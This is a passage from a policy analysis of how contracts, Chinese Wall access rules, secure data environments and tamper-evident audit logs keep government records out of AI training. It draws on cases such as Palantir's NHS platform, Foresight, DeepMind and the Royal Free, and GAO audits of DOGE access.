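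The widest gap is between business and consumer terms. By default, a caseworker who enters a claimant's details through the agency's account has a promise that they will stay out of training, while one who enters them into the same model through a free personal account does not. The DOGE staffer who reportedly ran a Grok-2 assistant on a personal website may have had business terms from xAI, consumer terms or something else. The agencies whose staff used it would have had no say in which terms applied.

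Low prices may also make a ban on training harder to enforce, because an agency that pays almost nothing has little money to withhold if the supplier breaks its promise. In September 2025 xAI agreed to sell Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency for 18 months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already made similar offers at a dollar or less. These prices look more like an attempt to win future customers than a way of buying data.

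### Palantir and the NHS

Britain's largest health data contract forbids much more than training on the data. In November 2023 NHS England, the body that then ran the health service in England, awarded a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million and lasting up to seven years. The group was to build the Federated Data Platform, software that brings together data such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and bed numbers. Palantir isn't a frontier AI developer, but its software can run other companies' models.

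NHS England says Palantir is a processor that does not control the data and may not access, use or share it for its own purposes. That would rule out everything in the first table above, because training, testing and making synthetic records for a commercial product would all be Palantir's own purposes. NHS England also hired a separate company, IQVIA, to supply the technology that removes or masks patients' identities.

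Critics doubt that the public can rely on the NHS's assurance, because patients could not read most of the contract behind it. When NHS England published the contract, the Good Law Project, a campaign group, counted 417 of its 586 pages as completely blacked out. NHS England usually defends such redactions on grounds of commercial confidentiality, which is a fair reason to hide prices but a poor one for hiding a limit on what a supplier may do with patients' records.

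The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, has opposed the choice of Palantir, and campaigners object to the company's work for the US military and for immigration enforcement. Palantir replies that it sells software and is not in the business of selling or mining its customers' data. Nobody has shown that it used NHS records for its own products.

The critics' point about dependence is stronger. Palantir entered the NHS in March 2020 with a pandemic data project priced at £1, went on to win paid work, and then won the much larger contract. It did not need to misuse any records to gain from this, because its staff learned how NHS data worked and NHS staff learned to use its tools. A ban on using data for the supplier's own purposes does not address that advantage, which rules on organisational conflicts of interest are supposed to do by keeping competition fair.

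Patients cannot use the NHS's national opt-out to keep their data off the platform. NHS England says this is because hospitals use identifiable data on it for direct care, which the opt-out has never covered, and other uses rely on data that does not identify anyone. So patients depend on the contract even more than claimants at the invented agency do. The agreement has a break point in 2027, which in 2026 was the main target for campaigners who want the NHS to leave. If it does leave, the terms on returning and deleting data will matter as much as the ban on misuse.

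### Where the terms stop working

These terms would not cover an engineer who copies an agency's records for the developer that employs her. A developer that has no contract with the agency is not bound by them. Even if the developer sells the agency a chatbot under GSA's clause, the clause covers data that goes into the model or comes out of it under the contract. A database copied onto a thumb drive did not enter or leave the model that way, as the developer's lawyers would surely argue. The agency would have to rely on the Privacy Act, whose criminal penalty applies to the engineer.

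Consent is the other weak point, and it is more troubling because a developer can rely on it without breaking its contract. M-25-22 lets an agency consent to training but does not require the person who consents to have no stake in the developer. If an agency head who owned shares in the developer signed a letter allowing it to train on claims data "to improve services for the public", the developer would have the permission its contract requires.

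An agency head who signed the letter without a waiver would very likely be committing a crime under section 208, and the Privacy Act's compatible-purpose test would also apply. But a head who said nothing and let an eager deputy sign would be much harder to prosecute, and claimants might never learn that the letter existed. It would help a lot if agencies published every consent before it took effect and an official outside the agency had to approve it.

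The agency must also be willing to enforce the contract. GSA's clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, which is a serious threat to a supplier, but an agency that has rebuilt its claims work around one assistant will hesitate to switch it off. After a termination for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. Claimants are not parties to the contract, and US courts seldom let outsiders enforce government contracts. If the agency head who gave the consent also decides whether to complain, there will probably be no complaint.

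## Firewalls between state records and model training

A contract can forbid a developer to train on state records, but the ban is easier to keep if the people and machines that train models can't reach the records. A firewall is a set of rules and technical barriers that prevents this access. Banks needed such barriers long before AI developers did, because one department may advise a company whose shares another department trades. In 1989 two British security consultants turned the banks' practice into a formal rule that a computer could enforce.

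### The Brewer-Nash rules

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, by Brewer and Nash, describes a model in which every file belongs to one company's dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. Two oil companies would share a class, for example, while a bank would be in a different one. An analyst may open any file at first, but once she reads one oil company's files, she can no longer open the other's. She can still open the bank's. Because her access depends on what she has already read, the computer keeps a table of who has opened which file.

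The model has two main rules:

- **Read rule.** A person may open a file only if, compared with every file they have opened before, it is in the same dataset or in a different conflict class.
- **Write rule.** A person may write to a file only if the read rule lets them open it and they cannot read any unsanitised file from a different dataset.

Let D(f) be the dataset of file f and C(f) its conflict class. A person may read f if, for every file g they have opened, either D(f) = D(g) or C(f) ≠ C(g). They may write to f only if they may read it and D(g) = D(f) for every unsanitised file g they can read. A file is unsanitised if it still reveals whom it is about.

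At the invented benefits agency, the claims database and the developer's training systems are the two datasets in one conflict class. The model applies to them because no one person should see both, even though they don't compete as oil companies do. The agency has also bought an AI assistant from the developer, and staff report its faults through a support desk. The desk's files are a third dataset, in a separate conflict class.

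Three people work there: the engineer on leave from the developer, a caseworker, and a technician whom the developer has stationed at the support desk and who can also use the developer's training systems.

| Person | Has already opened | Wants to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Training systems, in her old job | Read the claims database | The read rule refuses |
| Caseworker | Claims database | Read the support desk's files | Allowed |
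| Caseworker | Claims database | Paste a claimant's file into a support ticket | The write rule refuses |
| Technician | Training systems | Read the ticket | Allowed |
| Technician | Training systems and the ticket | Copy the ticket into a training set | The write rule refuses |

The read rule would stop the engineer from doing the job the agency hired her for. In practice, the agency's computer would probably give her access, because Brewer and Nash count only what a person has opened on the system itself, and the agency's system has no record of her years at the developer. For the rule to block her, someone would have to enter her work history before she first logged in.

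The Brewer-Nash model needs a write rule because the read rule alone would not keep claimants' records out of training data. Suppose the AI assistant misreads a payment, so the caseworker pastes the claimant's file into a ticket. The technician opens the ticket and adds it to a collection of hard cases for the next training run. Both have obeyed the read rule, since the caseworker has never seen the training systems and the technician has never opened the claims database, yet the claimant's record is in the training set. Brewer and Nash make the same point with two analysts who advise rival oil companies and share access to one bank's files.

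The write rule blocks this leak, but it also blocks ordinary work. A caseworker who can read both the claims database and the support desk can't write to either, so she couldn't correct a claimant's address. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that under the original rules a person can write to only one object, and only early on. He proposed letting the conflicts change as information moves. If the caseworker put a claimant's file on the support desk, the desk would then conflict with the training systems, and the technician would lose access to it.

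*Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) instead applies the write rule to each login session rather than to the person. In a claims session the caseworker could update claims but not write tickets, and in a support session she could write tickets but not see claims. The read rule would still apply to her across sessions. This is closer to how offices work, although it doesn't stop her from retyping what she remembers.

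The Brewer-Nash model lets sanitised information go anywhere, which is convenient for statistics and synthetic test records. Brewer and Nash assumed that sanitising was possible and did not address the problem of working out whom the information came from. That assumption is risky for medical notes, and it also matters a great deal for an AI model trained on claims. If the agency labels the weights sanitised, the rules let anyone have them. Otherwise, the weights must stay with the claims database. The reliability of the label depends on the evidence about what the weights can reveal.

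### Building the barrier

Separate accounts are the simplest way to apply these rules. The engineer would use an agency laptop and login, and the developer would suspend her company login until she returned. The agency would keep the claims on storage that nobody at the developer administers. The machines used for the migration would have no working USB ports or internet access. A network that blocked connections to unapproved storage would probably have stopped the DOGE team's sharing through Cloudflare, even without monitoring.

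The documented barriers between a company and state records can differ from the actual ones. In July 2026, NHS England admitted that its paperwork on the Federated Data Platform had failed to disclose that Palantir staff can see identifiable patient data (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*). This isn't evidence that Palantir misused anything, since engineers who maintain a system often need to see what is in it, but anyone who relied on the paperwork would have misjudged the barrier.

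A stronger design keeps the records in one secure environment, where approved people log in to analyse them and may take out results but not records. In the invented agency's migration, the engineer could send in her code, the agency's permanent staff would run it on the real claims, and she would get back a count of errors.

Someone outside the project then has to check what leaves. They would approve a table of average payments by region, but not one showing that one person in a small village receives a payment for a rare illness. The check is useless if data can leave another way. UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million volunteers, had a breach in which copies of its data appeared online. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by the campaign group medConfidential, says that UK Biobank's supposedly safe platform had a function for downloading everything, and puts the main tables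 at about 20 gigabytes.

Some legitimate work can't be done entirely inside secure environments, though. In May 2026, members of a data strategy panel noted that some research requires taking data out, for example to combine it with other countries' datasets, and the panel asked for guidance on doing this safely (NHS England, 2026). Checkers also can't inspect a trained model as they would a table, because they can't tell from its billions of weights which patients' details it contains.

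The developer can also put a barrier at its own end. It can require each batch of training data to have a provenance record that lists its source, who obtained it, under what permission, and which models the company trained on it. Loading software would reject any batch without a record. If the engineer came back with a folder of "sanitised" case histories, she would have to declare their source or invent one. A determined liar could still get data through, but the false entry would include a name and a date. The bigger problem is that the developer controls this check and profits from the data it admits, so an agency would want the right to inspect the records.

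An engineer might leave an AI developer for a government job, open the state's benefits claims database, and then return to the developer. Under the Brewer-Nash model, her access history never expires, so the firewall would bar her from the training systems permanently. Few engineers would take a government job on those terms. A cooling-off period is a compromise in which, for a year or two after returning, she could not work on anything related to benefits or help choose training data. This works for knowledge that goes stale, such as a rival's price, but it gives no protection against a copied database, because 50 million case histories will still be useful two years later.

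### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that took effect in March 2025, will require secure environments for reusing much of Europe's health data. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029. Hospitals and other holders of health records will have to supply them for approved projects, and a health data access body in each country will decide who may use the records and for what.

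AI developers can apply for access to the data. The permitted purposes include scientific research related to health, and the regulation specifically mentions training and testing algorithms. It forbids using the data for advertising, for setting insurance or credit terms, or for decisions that harm the people in the records. Training a model to price insurance would therefore be prohibited, while training one to read X-rays would probably qualify. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to persuade the access body that its training was health research, which should be difficult.

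A successful applicant gets a permit, initially for up to ten years, that specifies the purpose and limits who may open the data. Each authorised person logs in individually to a "secure processing environment" and usually sees anonymised data, or data with names replaced by codes if the project needs it. They may download only non-personal data, and the access body must review each download request. A company that extracts personal data or tries to re-identify patients faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The access body can also bar the company for up to five years. Patients can opt out of having their data reused, with some exceptions.

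Unlike Brewer and Nash's rules, these allow a researcher who uses a developer's training systems every day to read the health records too, provided she does so inside the environment. The regulation in effect drops the read rule and relies on controlling what leaves the environment.

Much of the protection depends on the check made before a project's results leave, and nobody has settled how that check should work for a trained model. The results must contain only anonymous data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A developer might therefore have to show that nobody could extract patients' details from the weights before it could take the model away.

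### Foresight

England has already had to deal with a model trained inside a secure environment. Foresight, built by researchers at University College London and King's College London, predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. An earlier version used the records of 1.5 million patients at one hospital, according to the researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025). The new version used the records of about 57 million people. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the data at more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023.

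The barrier between companies and patient data seems to have held. Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that Foresight used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and that Meta got no access to patient data. Open weights help because researchers can bring a copy inside the firewall and send nothing back. Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which both have an interest in AI models, supplied the computing power. NHS England says that neither could see the data, the model or its outputs, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary.

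Doctors objected because GPs (family doctors) had supplied the patient records during the pandemic for Covid-19 purposes only. A joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that these records were training an AI model, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The committee asked NHS England to pause the processing and refer itself to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it.

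In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025), a health minister later explained how the project had got permission. NHS bodies had agreed to share data with a consortium of universities and to let the consortium's own oversight committee, which included an NHS representative, approve individual projects. Independent advisers had reviewed the overall agreement many times, but never the individual projects.

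Two weeks after the pause, NHS England asked its advisory group about eight other projects from the same programme. A majority of the group opposed four of them, mostly because Covid-19 was not central enough, according to the minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). The projects were ordinary studies of subjects such as dental emergencies and heart disease, and the group did not consider Foresight. But if half of a sample failed an outside check, the committee's own approvals were a weak safeguard. The group also advised the institutions responsible for the data to find out what people use any resulting models for after a project ends.

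In July 2025 medConfidential (2025) complained to the ICO that NHS England had been unable to show it had met its own obligations over the data. The ICO has said little in public, and in September it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight from a requester, according to its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). medConfidential says the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project and held NHS England responsible for the data, but also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. This summary needs some caution because medConfidential is a party to the dispute.

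The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. Before NHS England cut off their access, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and measured how well it predicted Covid outcomes, but had not asked to export any results. According to medConfidential, the government issued a direction in 2026 allowing wider reuse of the GP records, which may remove the original objection, but the project was still on hold in late summer.

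NHS England says the trained model, like the data, stays in the secure environment at all times. This is a problem for the researchers, who hope to test the model in other countries and eventually use it in patient care. One solution could be to send a patient's record into the environment and return only the prediction. The model's weights would stay inside, but hospitals would have to keep sending new records.

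*Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (medConfidential, 2026) argues that knowledge, such as which patients benefit from a drug, should leave the system holding the records, but a huge file that may have patient data embedded in it should not. This is a good rule for research, since other doctors can check a finding. It works less well for a tool whose whole value lies in making predictions, and a blanket ban on releasing such files would rule out models that could pass a rigorous test.

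### DeepMind and the Royal Free

Foresight's researchers worked for universities, but a decade earlier a British hospital group had given identifiable patient records directly to an AI company. In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals, agreed to share the records with DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app to warn doctors of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can quickly become fatal. The app applied a standard NHS formula to blood tests and did not use AI.

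The trust sent DeepMind records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom had no kidney injury. The records went back five years and could reveal HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions. Few patients knew about it until New Scientist reported on the agreement in April 2016. The trust and DeepMind replied that the data was for patients' direct care, for which British hospitals can usually share records without asking each patient.

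DeepMind promised to keep the records separate from Google and never to link them with Google accounts, products or services. In July 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, to scrutinise its health work and publish reports.

In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law by supplying patient records to DeepMind to test the safety of its Streams app. Patients would not have expected this use, and the trust had not shown why the test needed so many records. The finding was against the trust rather than DeepMind because the trust was legally in charge of the data and DeepMind was its processor. Denham did not fine the trust but required it to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an outside audit. The law firm that did the audit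 concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful, and the ICO closed the case the next year. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data.

Nobody has shown that DeepMind trained a model on the records or that Google combined them with its own data. But a reorganisation broke the promise of separation. In June 2018 the review panel suggested that DeepMind's health team find ways to entrench its separation from Google's parent company, Alphabet, so that its commitments would last. Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division.

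DeepMind said that the hospitals still controlled the data and that none would move without their consent. It also closed the review panel, saying that a body designed for a British company did not suit a global one. The reviewers could commission audits and publish criticism, but they could not block the move to Google or stop the company from closing the panel. In 2019 the Royal Free and most of DeepMind's other hospital partners transferred their contracts to Google, but a hospital in Yeovil declined. Google announced in 2021 that it would retire Streams.

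Andrew Prismall, a former patient at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of all 1.6 million patients whose records DeepMind received. English law lets one person sue for a group only if everyone in it has the same interest, so the courts had to judge the claim by its weakest member, such as someone whose record showed a brief visit and nothing sensitive. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023 and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024, without any court deciding whether DeepMind should have had the records. Some patients might have won on their own, but few people would risk the legal costs for a small award.

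### Where firewalls fail

No barrier can make people forget what they have learned. An engineer on loan to an agency can't memorise 50 million records, but she will remember which details best predict a false claim and how the agency chooses which claims to investigate. After returning to the developer, she could use this knowledge to design a fraud-detection product without opening the agency's files. Claimants would lose little privacy, but rival companies would be at a disadvantage, and the agency's checks might no longer be secret. Cooling-off periods apply only to people who leave one job for the other, so they would not cover part-time reservists such as the executives in Detachment 201.

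The Brewer-Nash rules apply to people who open files and don't cover whoever gives those people orders, so an owner can direct staff on both sides of a firewall without reading anything. A firewall between DOGE and xAI in early 2025 would have depended on people on both sides who answered to Musk. There is no public evidence that he ordered anyone to pass records across. But at the Social Security Administration, the job that would normally include running such a barrier later went to Aram Moghaddassi, who came from Musk's companies. A firewall against an owner needs someone in charge of user accounts whom the owner can't dismiss.

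A corporate merger can remove a firewall without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the invented agency stores its claims with a small hosting company that trains no models, and a frontier developer buys that company. If the combined firm treats the two datasets as one, the Brewer-Nash read rule will let its staff open both, because the rule only separates different datasets. The agency could guard against this with a contract that requires the host to return and delete the records before any sale. The consent required from DeepMind's hospitals was a weaker protection, because the companies had already made their decision and a hospital whose doctors relied on the app had a strong reason to agree.

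Hurried exceptions may be the most common way firewalls fail. Brewer and Nash considered what happens when an analyst falls ill and her manager wants a colleague to take over her files. The handover is safe only if the colleague has never opened a rival company's files. Nobody can know that without a complete access history, which a manager under pressure may not check.

Emergency exceptions also tend to outlast the emergency. The pandemic justified collecting GP records quickly and letting researchers approve their own projects, but the crisis was long over when the Foresight team used this route. At the invented agency, the payment system might fail on a Friday, and a manager might give the engineer full database access so that people get paid on Monday. That could well be the right decision, but the engineer may still have the access months later unless the manager sets it to expire when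 granting it.

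## Audit logs

An audit log records who did what to which data and when. When an agency lets an engineer through its firewall in an emergency, the log is the main way to find out whether she did anything beyond the work she was let in to do. The log has to name the right person, and someone she cannot overrule has to keep and read it. In early 2025 the US Treasury's payments bureau was collecting and reviewing its logs as its own rules required, but it did not notice that an official had emailed out a file on more than 350 people until after the official had left.

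### What an entry should hold

Suppose the invented engineer copies the benefits agency's claims table one evening. A useful log entry would have seven fields.

| Field | Invented entry | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The engineer's own account | A shared account could be anyone on the team |
| Role | Migration engineer, on leave from an AI developer | The outside employer stays out of sight |
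| Record | Claims table, 50 million rows | The agency cannot tell which claimants to warn |
| Action | Export | Reading a record looks the same as copying it |
| Time | 3 March, 23:40 | Nobody can match the entry with her shifts or with other logs |
| Stated purpose | Job ticket for the move to the new system | Nobody can compare what she did with what she was asked to do |
| Destination | The new claims server | The copy could be anywhere |

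Each log entry should identify the records accessed without repeating their contents. If entries included names and diagnoses, the log would duplicate sensitive data from the claims database, and access to the log would need to be monitored too.

US rules are weakest on logging why someone accessed data. The security controls that NIST, the US standards institute, publishes for federal agencies call for logs that show the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and who was involved, but not the reason for it. The Privacy Act requires an agency to note the purpose and recipient when it discloses someone's record, and to keep the note for at least five years. This requirement does not apply when the agency's own staff, including engineers, open the record for their work.

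A purpose field is easy to fill with something useless, such as "maintenance". It works much better if it must refer to something another person created, like a job ticket or a claim number, because a reviewer can then check that the ticket or claim existed and covered the table accessed.

For training data, the most important thing for an audit log to record is where the data was copied. The engineer has to read all 50 million records to do her job, so a log entry showing that she read them is little evidence of misuse, but a copy sent anywhere except the new server would be hard to explain. The Social Security Administration lacks this information about the DOGE team's Cloudflare transfers.

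### The Treasury payments audit

The best public test of a federal agency's logs is GAO's April 2026 audit of the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which handles payments for most of the federal government. Two members of the Treasury's DOGE team, called employee A and employee B in the audit, had access to the bureau's payment systems between 20 January and 11 April 2025. The auditors compared the access managers had approved with the access the accounts actually had, read the logs, and reviewed the bureau's forensic analysis of employee B's laptop.

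Of 15 controls picked from the NIST catalogue, one was dropped because the bureau could not show whether employee B had worked from another site. The bureau had fully implemented five of the remaining 14.

| Area | Controls | Fully implemented | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| System access | 5 | 0 | Screening, training, signed rules, correct access level, exit steps |
| System integrity | 2 | 1 | None; the other control did not apply, as the team changed no systems |
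| Confidentiality | 4 | 2 | Encrypting and blocking data sent outside the bureau |
| Monitoring | 3 | 2 | Spotting unauthorised use |

The two controls on collecting and reviewing logs were among the five that passed, so the poor score came from failures in other controls.

Employee A never had an account. Bureau staff opened the payment systems on request and showed the data on their own screens, which officials called "over the shoulder" access. The logs from those sessions do not identify employee A, and the bureau could not give the auditors a full list of the systems involved. Employee A also held the delegated duties of the Fiscal Assistant Secretary, the Treasury official who oversees the bureau, so bureau staff would have found employee A's requests the hardest to refuse.

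An eighth field, "on whose behalf", would fix much of this. The employee accessing the data would enter the name of whoever asked to see it. This would depend on junior employees being willing to name their superiors, which is a good reason to make the field compulsory for everyone.

Employee B did have accounts and could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. The bureau mistakenly gave one of those accounts permission to change data in the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to create and certify payments. The request had switched several times between read-only and read/write access before a manager approved it, and the administrator misread what had been agreed. The error lasted from 31 January to 1 February 2025. Officials said employee B first accessed the system on 5 February, and the auditors found no sign of changes. The logs were useful here because an outsider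 could use them to date the error and rule out damage.

The audit logs did not help with a spreadsheet that employee A had requested from a member of the bureau's staff. It listed payments that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had made over three days in January, with the names and amounts for more than 350 people. Employee A passed it to employee B, who emailed it on 30 January to two DOGE members at the General Services Administration. Nobody had approved the transfer. The email also contained the spreadsheet's password, so the auditors treated the file as unencrypted.

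The bureau's leak-detection software and the daily reports that staff reviewed mainly covered personal data going to recipients outside the federal government, so neither caught an email to another agency. Officials found the email only when they examined employee B's laptop after employee B resigned on 6 February, and the Treasury disclosed it to a court in March. Officials also learned that employee B had tried to connect a removable storage device, which the laptop blocked. The auditors could not find out what the device was for because employee B did not answer them.

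Employee B left without finishing the security training or signing the bureau's IT rules. Officials had assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed. Nobody held an exit interview either, though both the bureau and the Treasury considered it the Treasury's responsibility. An exit interview is particularly useful when the concern is a conflict of interest, because the agency can ask where someone is going next and whether they still have any of its data.

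The bureau agreed with three of the six recommendations. It promised to complete training before giving access, to check that access matches what managers approved, and to add controls on sensitive data sent by email. It did not say whether it accepted the other three. It replied that the Treasury's security manual already set the minimum for screening, and it stressed, on signed rules and exit interviews, that employee B had worked for the Treasury, not the bureau. Officials rated the emailed file as "low risk" because it contained no social security numbers, addresses or birth dates. That is a reasonable view of this file. However, the officials could not document that the privacy officer had agreed, because the conversation was by phone and the officer had since retired.

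GAO reported that the bureau had not implemented the recommendations as of September 2026. GAO plans a second report on the Treasury, covering its other branches and the months after 11 April 2025.

### The labor board

On the day it published the Treasury audit, GAO also reported on the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. Two DOGE staff had joined the board on 16 April 2025 under agreements that ran until 25 July. They asked for access to all seven of its human resources systems, and the board set up accounts that covered two of them. The staff never collected their laptops. Sign-in logs showed no use of either person's account, so the auditors concluded that neither had entered the systems.

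The report does not settle the allegation that brought the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) wide attention. PBS News' *NLRB whistleblower claims Musk's DOGE potentially caused significant security breach* (2025) reports that Daniel Berulis, a member of the board's IT staff, told Congress in April 2025 that DOGE had reached sensitive data in a way that could have led to a "significant cybersecurity breach". He said that people arrived in early March and opened the system that holds the board's case files, and that staff were told to keep no logs of the DOGE accounts. The board denied at the time that DOGE had asked for or received access, and said it had looked into his concerns and found no breach.

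GAO left out everything before 16 April to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's inspector general. It therefore did not examine the weeks Berulis described, and it tested human resources systems, whereas his claim was about case files. The report neither supports nor rebuts his claim.

The report also shows how routine account removal can quickly destroy evidence. The board deleted the two accounts in August 2025, a few weeks after the agreements expired and while the audit was under way. Removing unused accounts is good practice, but it left the auditors unable to check what the accounts had been permitted to do. According to the board, one account could create accounts for other people and delete documents from staff files. For three of the other systems, staff had asked for access only verbally, so there was no written record of what they had requested. An agency should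 keep the history of each account's permissions for as long as it keeps the log.

### Who keeps the log and who reads it

At the invented agency, the engineer will have administrator rights over the new database, so she could probably edit or switch off its built-in log. The agency can address this by immediately sending each new entry to a machine that another team runs. This protects against the engineer but does little against the head of technology, who oversees both her and the other team.

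Agencies have inspectors general for this kind of problem. They report to Congress as well as to the agency, and they can read logs without permission from the head of technology. But the president can remove them, and Donald Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

GAO answers to Congress, so no agency head can dismiss its auditors, but it has to ask agencies for their evidence. Its review of DOGE's access at six more agencies ran from March 2025 to September 2026. Four reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in total, but GAO could not determine whether team members could view personal information or change data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not supply a list of systems.

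*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agencies' reasons varied. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that the auditors could not act on a request from a committee's senior minority member. Three others cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complained of "an undue burden" on its work. The auditors replied that agencies, including some of these, had routinely given them such information before, and that the auditors must keep it as confidential as the agency's head does.

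Much of what the agencies did supply was paperwork about staff, which is no substitute for logs. The Education Department produced signed IT rules for five of its six DOGE members and never explained why it produced none for the sixth. An earlier audit had a similar problem with ethics paperwork. Newhouse (2026) reported in August, in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*, that GAO could not verify that all DOGE employees had completed the mandatory steps meant to prevent conflicts of interest.

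If agencies had to send a copy of their logs to an outside body as they wrote them, auditors would not need anyone's cooperation 18 months later. But a tax agency's log shows whom it is investigating, and a single store of every agency's logs would be an obvious target for hackers and for anyone in government who wanted to spy on investigators. The outside body could instead hold only a short code that would expose any later change to the log, while the agency keeps the contents.

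### Making changes visible

The short code comes from a hash function, which turns text of any length into a code of fixed size. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. The same text always produces the same code, and changing one letter produces a completely different one.

In a hash chain, the computer makes each fingerprint from the new log entry together with the previous fingerprint:

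h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the i-th entry and h_i is its fingerprint. Suppose a log has a million entries, and entry 400,000 shows the engineer exporting the claims table to an unknown server. If someone deletes that entry or changes the destination, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

Whoever controls the log could recompute the other 600,000 fingerprints in about a second on an ordinary computer. The chain only protects the log if the agency regularly sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside it, such as GAO or a court. A forged log would then not match the outsider's copy. The outsider learns nothing about any claimant from the fingerprint. Entries written since the last deposit could still be changed unnoticed, so hourly deposits leave far fewer entries exposed than yearly ones.

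With a hash chain, a claimant's lawyer who wanted to confirm that entry 400,000 was genuine would also need the entries after it, which concern other people. A Merkle tree solves this problem. The computer hashes each entry to produce a fingerprint, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, remains.

In a log with four entries whose fingerprints are a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)). To prove that the third entry is in the log, the agency hands over that entry, the fingerprint d and the combined fingerprint H(a, b). The lawyer hashes the entry to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the answer with the root that the outside body holds. The other three entries stay private if the agency adds a random number to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can check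 a guess at its contents against its fingerprint.

Each level halves the number of hashes, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so proving one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. For a day with ten million entries, it takes 24. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates, so the technology is not new or expensive.

Both methods show that nobody has altered the entries, but not that every action was logged. Even a perfect hash chain at the Treasury would have preserved a log that omitted employee A. If Berulis is right that staff were told not to log the DOGE accounts, a chain at the labor board would have contained no entries for those accounts.

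Systems can also be missing from the monitoring. GAO found that in December 2022 the IRS's inventory of systems holding taxpayer information left out seven that process tax returns, which limited the agency's efforts against unauthorised access. In August 2026 MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the IRS's inspector general had found required audit data missing from a cloud system that tracks the agency's equipment.

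An independent second record can reveal some omissions in the database log. For example, the agency's network equipment can count how much data leaves the building. If the database log shows no exports on a day when 100 gigabytes went out, the agency knows the log is missing something, though not yet what.

### The false-alarm problem

Someone still has to review a log, even if it is complete and accurate. Big agencies produce far more entries than people can read, so they rely on software to flag the suspicious ones.

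Suppose staff at an agency make ten million queries a day, of which ten are improper, and the software that checks the audit logs flags 90% of improper queries and 0.1% of proper ones. Each day it will flag nine improper queries and about 10,000 proper ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 will be real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take more than 100 people working full time.

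The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the share of queries that are improper (here one in a million), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Better detection barely helps, because raising d from 90% to 100% adds one real alert a day. The false-alarm rate is what matters. To make about half the alerts real, the software would have to flag only one proper query in a million.

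The Treasury faced a similar problem. Its lawyers told the auditors that it would be infeasible to review every email to another agency that contained unencrypted payment information, and the bureau said it had focused its software on outside recipients because staff send so much payment data every day. The objection to reviewing the emails was reasonable, but the auditors had also suggested blocking unencrypted payment data automatically. That requires no reviewer, and staff with a good reason to send a file can encrypt it.

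Agencies can also reduce the number of queries the software has to check. If each query must include a claim number, a computer can exclude every query about a claim assigned to the person asking. Suppose this removes 99% of the ten million queries and none of the improper ones. The software then checks 100,000 queries, raises about 100 false alarms and still finds nine real cases, so about one alert in 12 is real. Two reviewers could check those alerts in a morning. It is optimistic to assume that no improper queries are removed, since a caseworker could misuse a claim assigned to her, but the gain is large enough that the method would be worthwhile even if it missed a few cases.

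Another approach is to monitor the records that few people have a reason to open. *IRS Workers Snooped Through Private Tax Records, and 22 Were Not Fired* (Puri, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the IRS's inspector general, which found 86 suspicious accesses by 52 employees to the records of just 30 taxpayers, including officials, business leaders and entertainers. The snooping ran from 2022 through 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *IRS Employees Looked at Celebrities’ Tax Records* (2026). A canary record, which describes an invented person, takes this approach furthest because no caseworker has a reason to look it up.

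People could also help check who opens their records. Estonia lets residents see online which public bodies have looked up their data in many state registers, so they can spot, for example, a lookup by a clinic they have never visited. The IRS has been much less open. Puri reported that it had failed to notify 276 taxpayers of suspected unauthorised access to their records.

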